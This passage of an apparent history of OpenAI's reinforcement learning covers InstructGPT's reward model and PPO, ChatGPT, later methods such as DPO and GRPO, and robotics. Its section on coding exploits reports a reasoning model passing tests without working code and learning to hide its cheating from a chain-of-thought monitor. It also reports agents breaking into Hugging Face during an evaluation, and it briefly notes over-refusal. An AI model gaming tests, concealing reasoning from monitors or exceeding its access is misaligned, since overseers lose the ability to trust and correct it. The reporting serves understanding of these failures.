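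In the second step, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. For example, ranking four answers in the order A, B, C, D gives six comparisons: A is preferred to B, C and D, B to C and D, and C to D. Nine answers give 36 comparisons.

The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, while the 2020 summarization project had about 65,000. The gain in information was smaller than the increase in comparisons, because some comparisons can be inferred from others, as when A beat B and B beat C, so A beat C.

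This overlap caused trouble in training. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model saw the same answer in up to eight separate updates and overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by processing each ranking as a unit, which also meant running each answer through the network only once. The loss for one ranking is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{(w,\,l)} \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

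Here x is the prompt, y_w and y_l are the better and worse answers in a pair, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability, and gives the same result as the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the reward model scores A, B, C and D at 2, 1, 1 and 0. Four pairs differ by 1 and have a loss of 0.31 each. A and D differ by 2 and have a loss of 0.13, while B and C have equal scores and a loss of 0.69. The average loss is about 0.35, and training would reduce it mainly by separating B from C.

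The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. A larger one needed more compute and tended to be unstable in training, which made it a poor starting point for the value network.

### PPO and the loss of other skills

In the third step, the policy answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO updated the policy. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight answers per prompt. As in 2020, the supervised model served as the reference for a KL penalty on each token, and the value network started as a copy of the reward model. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.02. Labelers gave low ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2.

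The clipping range was the usual 0.2, but training went through each batch of 512 answers only once, in eight portions of 64. Like OpenAI Five, InstructGPT made little use of PPO's ability to learn repeatedly from the same data. Clipping still had some purpose because the policy had changed slightly by the second portion.

PPO made the models worse at several standard language tests, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They introduced PPO-ptx to counter it. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

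| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx keeps training the policy to predict ordinary text while PPO trains it to please the reward model. It maximizes

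$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\ln \pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

The first part is the familiar reward with its KL penalty, where x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer, r_θ is the reward model, π_φ is the policy and π^SFT is the reference model. In the second part, x is a passage from D_pretrain, GPT-3's original training text, and the logarithm measures how well the policy predicts it. If the probability of the correct next word falls from 50% to 25%, the logarithm falls from −0.69 to −1.39, which lowers the objective. The weight γ was 27.8, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary PPO. The program used eight pretraining passages per episode, which doubled the training time.

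Strengthening the KL penalty, which seems like a simpler solution, did not fully restore the lost skills and sharply reduced the reward. The researchers tested this on their smallest model, with values of β up to 2, a hundred times the normal setting. The skills probably did not fully return because the penalty only compares the two models on answers to customers' prompts, and those prompts rarely require skills such as translating French.

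PPO-ptx was only a partial remedy. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. PPO was not the only cause of the decline, because the model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8.

OpenAI Five and Dactyl had no equivalent problem, because they began training with no skills to protect.

### Results and cost

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose text they had not used in training. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

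Part of that gap arose because GPT-3 had not been prompted to follow instructions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-3 with a prefix containing examples before each prompt. Two of them, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and Almeida's won. InstructGPT still beat GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time.

InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. This is the best evidence that the reward model and PPO helped, though it doesn't show that PPO was the best way to use the reward model. In the WebGPT project, choosing the best of 64 answers had worked better than PPO, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't report that comparison for InstructGPT.

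Fine-tuning on public language tests rewritten as instructions was much less effective. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 models trained on two such collections, FLAN and T0, 78% and 79% of the time. The collections are mostly tasks a program can grade, such as classification. But only about 18% of customers' prompts were for classification or question answering, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

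InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3, but not on every measure. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the March paper reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the conference version. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

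When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be biased and offensive, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

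All this was cheap compared with pretraining.

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

OpenAI Five's main run, which taught an agent Dota from scratch, had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, nearly 13 times as much as PPO-ptx. OpenAI suggested that so little extra training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt.

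The models on sale differed slightly from those in the paper. OpenAI mentioned a "slightly different training method" in a footnote to the January announcement, and later disclosed that it had trained two of its instruction models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The first of the models on sale to be trained with PPO was text-davinci-003. The paper is good evidence that PPO worked in OpenAI's experiments, but any early customer enthusiasm for InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence about PPO.

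### Whose preferences the models learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 had learned the preferences of a particular group of people working for pay under OpenAI's instructions, and didn't claim to have aligned it with "human values".

Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the training data was in English. The labels also depended on the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room, and on the customers, who chose what to ask. OpenAI had admitted most of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

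Any two labelers gave the same preference only about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers usually had just one person judge each comparison. A reward model trained this way tends towards an average view. The researchers noted that this may be wrong for text that mainly affects a minority, whose opinions perhaps should count for more.

Some evidence suggested that the models had learned preferences shared by people beyond the 40 original labelers. New labelers, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. But the new labelers came from the same two companies as the original ones, so these results don't show that other groups of users would agree.

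While collecting training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they put truth and harmlessness first, because those were what they "really care about". InstructGPT's answers reflected the training instructions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a paragraph of tips, including switching bar codes. The researchers wrote that this tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

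Another instruction asked labelers to reward humility, and the researchers suspected that this had taught the model to hedge. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately, then listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. Like the copying in 2019, this fault probably came from the labels.

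### What changed after the summarization work

The basic procedure was the same as in 2020. Most comparisons still used text from supervised models, with only some from PPO policies. The main differences were the tasks and the people who supplied them.

| | Summarization (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarizing Reddit posts | Whatever customers asked for |
| Labelers | About 80 | About 40 |
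| Each judgment | The better of two | A ranking of four to nine |
| Largest policy trained with PPO | 6.7 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
| Passes over each PPO batch | 4 | 1 |
| Pretraining text during PPO | No | Yes |

The wider range of tasks made the labels harder to define. A labeler can check a Reddit summary against the post, but has to guess what a customer wanted from a prompt, often without knowing where the answer will appear. Labelers still agreed with each other about as often as the researchers had in 2020.

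The models also followed some kinds of instruction that were very rare in their training data, such as questions about computer code and requests in other languages. The researchers didn't measure this systematically, and one request in Swedish for a story about a frog produced a story mostly in English. The results were still encouraging, because people can't label examples of every task.

### ChatGPT

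OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on somewhat different data. ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year.

For the demonstrations, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see suggestions from a model while writing the assistant's part. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue.

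To collect comparisons, OpenAI had trainers talk to the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then trained reward models on the rankings, ran PPO, and repeated the process several times. Ziegler and colleagues had proposed this kind of batched collection in 2019.

The announcement included no model size, number of labels or comparison with a version trained only on demonstrations, so it is impossible to say how much PPO contributed to ChatGPT's quality. The chat format, free access and stronger base model could each have mattered more to the public than PPO.

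OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" with which to correct them. Training it to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer. Demonstrations were also a problem, because the right answer depends on what the model knows, but trainers write answers from their own knowledge. If a trainer confidently states a fact that the model never learned, the model may learn to state things confidently whether it knows them or not.

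ChatGPT was also wordy. OpenAI blamed this on over-optimization and on trainers who, like the labelers of 2020, preferred longer answers.

John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, came first in the announcement's list of contributors, ahead of Barret Zoph, Christina Kim and Jacob Hilton. Patel introduced Schulman in a 2024 interview as the person who had led ChatGPT's creation. According to The Verge (2024), Schulman made the final decision to launch in mid-November, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to finish in time.

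Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tested the chatbot and liked it, but that "no one really raved about it." But Liam Fedus, another member of the team, told The Verge that about 10% of the testers used it every day, and Kim remembered two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

People inside OpenAI had reason to be unimpressed by ChatGPT, because they were comparing it with GPT-4, a much stronger model that had already finished training but that the public hadn't seen. Greg Brockman told Forbes in February 2023, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year after the launch, Business Insider reported that Brockman recalled the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. Fedus added that Meta had withdrawn its own language model, Galactica, a week before ChatGPT's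 launch, after it produced inaccurate information.

These are mostly memories from after ChatGPT became famous, when surprise made a better story. But some employees had recorded their expectations beforehand in a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

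## Reinforcement learning at OpenAI after ChatGPT (2023 to 2026)

OpenAI named PPO as a training method when it launched ChatGPT, and again in March 2023 in the system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's safety. Since then, researchers elsewhere have shown that simpler methods can often replace PPO. OpenAI's reinforcement learning has also moved towards tasks where a program can check the answer, so the reward is again something like a game's score.

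### Learning from comparisons without PPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in May 2023, trains on comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, therefore class it as a one-stage method. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the one that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies. Rearranging that formula gives the reward that a policy implies for an answer, which is β ln(π/ρ) plus a constant. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two of them:

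$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\rho(A)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\rho(B)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write A and one-twentieth as likely to write B. The natural log of 20 is about 3.0, so the difference is 0.1 × (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, which implies a 65% chance that a person prefers A. If people chose A, training adjusts the policy to raise that probability. The policy doesn't have to generate any responses during training.

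REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992, does reinforcement learning without PPO's value network or clipping. In a variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other answers. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the first has an advantage of 3 − 1/3 = 2.67, the middle two have 0, and the last has −2.67. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

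Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the average of the whole group from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the same four scores into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, so it is essentially PPO without the value network.

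### Was PPO necessary?

Early comparisons favored other methods over PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 summarization work, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Arash Ahmadian and colleagues, mostly at the company Cohere, ran a similar test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. RLOO with four answers per prompt won about 78% of the time, PPO 68% and DPO 67%. Even plain REINFORCE did slightly better than PPO.

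Ahmadian and colleagues argued that language models have little need for PPO's protection against destructive updates. Unlike an agent that starts from random parameters, a pretrained and fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are steadier. In their runs, PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average.

Other tests favored PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that a well-tuned PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, including competitive programming. Normalizing the advantages, which PPO2 already did in 2017, was one of the steps that made the difference. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Hamish Ivison and colleagues also found PPO ahead, but by at most 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data improved some results by up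 to 8 points, so the data mattered more than the algorithm.

The value network has had mixed results too. When DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems for its 2025 paper on the model R1, PPO did clearly worse with λ at 0.95, a common setting in generalized advantage estimation, but nearly caught up with λ at 1. The higher setting uses the actual result instead of the network's later predictions, so PPO did better when it relied less on its value network. But in *VAPO* (2025), ByteDance used a value network successfully after training it in advance and changing how advantages were estimated. Its model scored 60.4 on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 50 for a leading variant of GRPO.

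PPO was probably the convenient choice in 2019, not the only one that would have worked. REINFORCE had been available for 27 years, although DPO didn't exist yet. The 2024 experiments can't fully show whether another method would have worked in 2019, because they used models about nine times the size of the GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained, and better pretraining is supposed to make PPO's safeguards unnecessary.

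OpenAI has disclosed little about the algorithms it now uses to train its models. In December 2024 it began offering DPO to customers who wanted to fine-tune its models, but that doesn't show whether it uses DPO itself. When it announced o1, its first reasoning model, it mentioned a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" without naming it. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as largely the product of repeating "a straightforward optimization step" with enormous amounts of computing, but doesn't identify the step. OpenAI may be using a descendant of PPO, but nobody outside the company can tell from these descriptions.

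### Answers that a program can check

OpenAI released the first version of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long stretch of working, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Bob McGrew, who had worked on Dactyl and later led research at OpenAI, gives the example of multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do on paper but not instantly. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says pretraining wasn't enough because people publish their conclusions but rarely the thinking that led to them, so the model had to learn how to think on its own.

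This resembles the problem Zaremba described in robotics, where there was too little recorded human behaviour to imitate. For reasoning, though, OpenAI could start from a model that already contained a great deal of knowledge, and a program could check many of the results.

Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem whose answer is 80, and only one reaches it. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so nobody has to judge the working. GRPO then gives the right solution an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems need to be neither too easy nor too hard. Cobbe and colleagues had also marked solutions by their final answers in 2021, but they used the marks only to train a verifier that chose between finished solutions, whereas GRPO uses them to train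 the model that writes the solutions.

Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and treats it as a separate stage from RLHF, which mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to measure. So human feedback is still used, but it is now one of several stages.

### Exploits in coding tasks

A program that checks answers can have loopholes, just as a game can. In March 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, led by Bowen Baker, the first author of the hide-and-seek paper. His co-authors included Leo Gao, who had measured over-optimization in 2022, as well as Pachocki and Zaremba.

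OpenAI researchers studied a reasoning model during training on programming tasks, where it earned a reward if its code passed automatic tests. Like the agent that scored highly in CoastRunners without finishing the race, the model found ways to get a passing result without writing working code. Two of these exploits worked on so many tasks that they became widespread during training.

Unlike in 2016, the model often wrote down what it was about to do. GPT-4o caught 95% of these exploits when it read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final code.

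Baker and his co-authors then penalized the model for thinking about cheating. This helped a little at first. With enough training, however, the model learned to avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it, so the monitor could no longer catch it. The researchers recommended not training the chain of thought directly, even if this had drawbacks, so that people could go on reading it.

OpenAI has tried to follow that rule. According to Pachocki, the company hid o1's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it more presentable through training, and only secondarily to stop competitors from copying it. But he now reports that monitoring is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can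 do more without writing it out.

He mentions one serious failure, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly out of bounds. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August 2026 investigation that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Because this happened in a test and not in training, it isn't strictly a reward exploit, but it does look like the behaviour one would expect from models trained for a long time on rewards from graders.

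### Beyond checkable answers

Checkable rewards don't cover most of what people ask a model to do. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. OpenAI has been trying to narrow the gap. A model developed by three of its researchers reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require written proofs. The researchers used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Yann Dubois, who helps lead OpenAI's work on training after pretraining, discussed a similar move from coding contests to "messy, real-world work" in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, a 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk.

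To train behaviour such as honesty, OpenAI rewards a model for acting consistently with a written specification or a model of preferences. Pachocki says another AI usually judges this. The reward again depends on judgment, as in 2017, but a person no longer makes each judgment. Pachocki considers the method effective on average but brittle in situations that training didn't cover.

### From Dota and the robot hand to reasoning models

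Pachocki and Szymon Sidor are the strongest personal link between OpenAI Five and the reasoning models. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow gave OpenAI its first convincing evidence that it could scale up their training. Pachocki recalls spending the night of that result at the office with Sidor, thinking about what it would mean to see machines smarter than people.

Pachocki and Sidor describe the continuity mainly as a way of working. In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), an interview on the podcast Before AGI, Pachocki says that much of OpenAI was developing new reinforcement learning algorithms when he and Sidor began working on Dota. They built the infrastructure to scale up an existing algorithm "very naively", expecting it to fail and show them what was missing. It kept working, so they spent two years scaling it. Sidor's later account is not just hindsight, because he said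 much the same while the project was under way, in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, where he described most of the work as engineering.

They also learned to look for bugs. Sidor recalls that his first post for OpenAI was about features that disappeared because of how a program processed colour, which matches the invisible fish in Seaquest. Pachocki says that getting models to develop their own ways of thinking also took "a lot of bug fixing".

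But Pachocki's essay traces OpenAI's belief in scale to about 2017 and to three lines of work: self-play, robotics and, "in retrospect most notably", Radford's recurrent networks for language. It doesn't give Dota the main credit. McGrew says that some ideas from robotics "later played into large language models", but he doesn't name them in that answer. He dates the development of reasoning at OpenAI to 2021, after the founders of Anthropic had left. None of these accounts shows that code or a specific algorithm passed from the games to the reasoning models.

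Several other researchers also moved from robotics to reasoning models. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on the Rubik's cube project, ran the reasoning models team and was in the core group behind o1 and its successor o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Ilge Akkaya, first author of the Rubik's cube paper, was on the o1 team, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Ashvin Nair had worked on robotics at Berkeley and interned at OpenAI in 2017. He worked on o1 and o3 while the reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025).

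Many of these people have since left OpenAI. Schulman went to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. McGrew left in September 2024 and Radford that December. Nair now works at Cursor, which makes programming tools. Tworek left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do at OpenAI.

Tworek's reasons concern reinforcement learning as well as OpenAI. He once expected scaling up reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he now thinks AI also needs to keep learning after training and to perceive the world through several senses. His new company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million.

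### The robotics team returns and dissolves again

OpenAI began hiring for robotics again in 2024, more than three years after it closed its first robotics team in October 2020. (The closure became public in 2021.) That June, Wodecki (2024) reported in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* that the new hires would be among the team's first members, according to job listings. The team was to train models that handle images as well as text, for robots built by partner companies. One partner, the humanoid robot maker Figure, ended the arrangement in February 2025, saying it would develop its own AI.

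OpenAI then started work on its own hardware. By 19 September 2026 it was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026). The jobs included designing gears and motors, managing suppliers and collecting data from real robots around the clock.

Less than two months later, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the stand-alone robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, while the hardware and applied staff moved to an organization under Greg Brockman. OpenAI's stand at a robotics conference that week, booked before the change, stood empty. The company says it is still committed to robots, and Altman aims to show a humanoid in public in 2027.

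In 2020, OpenAI's explanation was that robotics lacked the data for pretraining. The company now says that general models such as GPT-6 Astra, pretrained on other kinds of data, can control robots directly. At the start of 2026, its researchers still expected to build on Sora, its video generator, much as Zaremba had once hoped to use a model that understood video. McGrew says that his team spent years on one Rubik's cube, whereas a robotics company that builds on today's models can in months teach robots to fold laundry, handle cardboard and pack eggs.

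Money may have mattered too, as it may have in 2020. Shao notes that OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. It had already dropped Sora to free computing power for its main products.

The technical evidence for the change is promising but incomplete. In an Nvidia study, an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of simulated handling tasks, compared with 51.0% for specialized robot models. O'Shei (2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*) objects that real machines often don't match such scores, and that a model in a distant data centre responds too slowly and depends on a network connection. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 did well at coarse movements but succeeded only 10% of the time at a puzzle requiring precise contact and force control.
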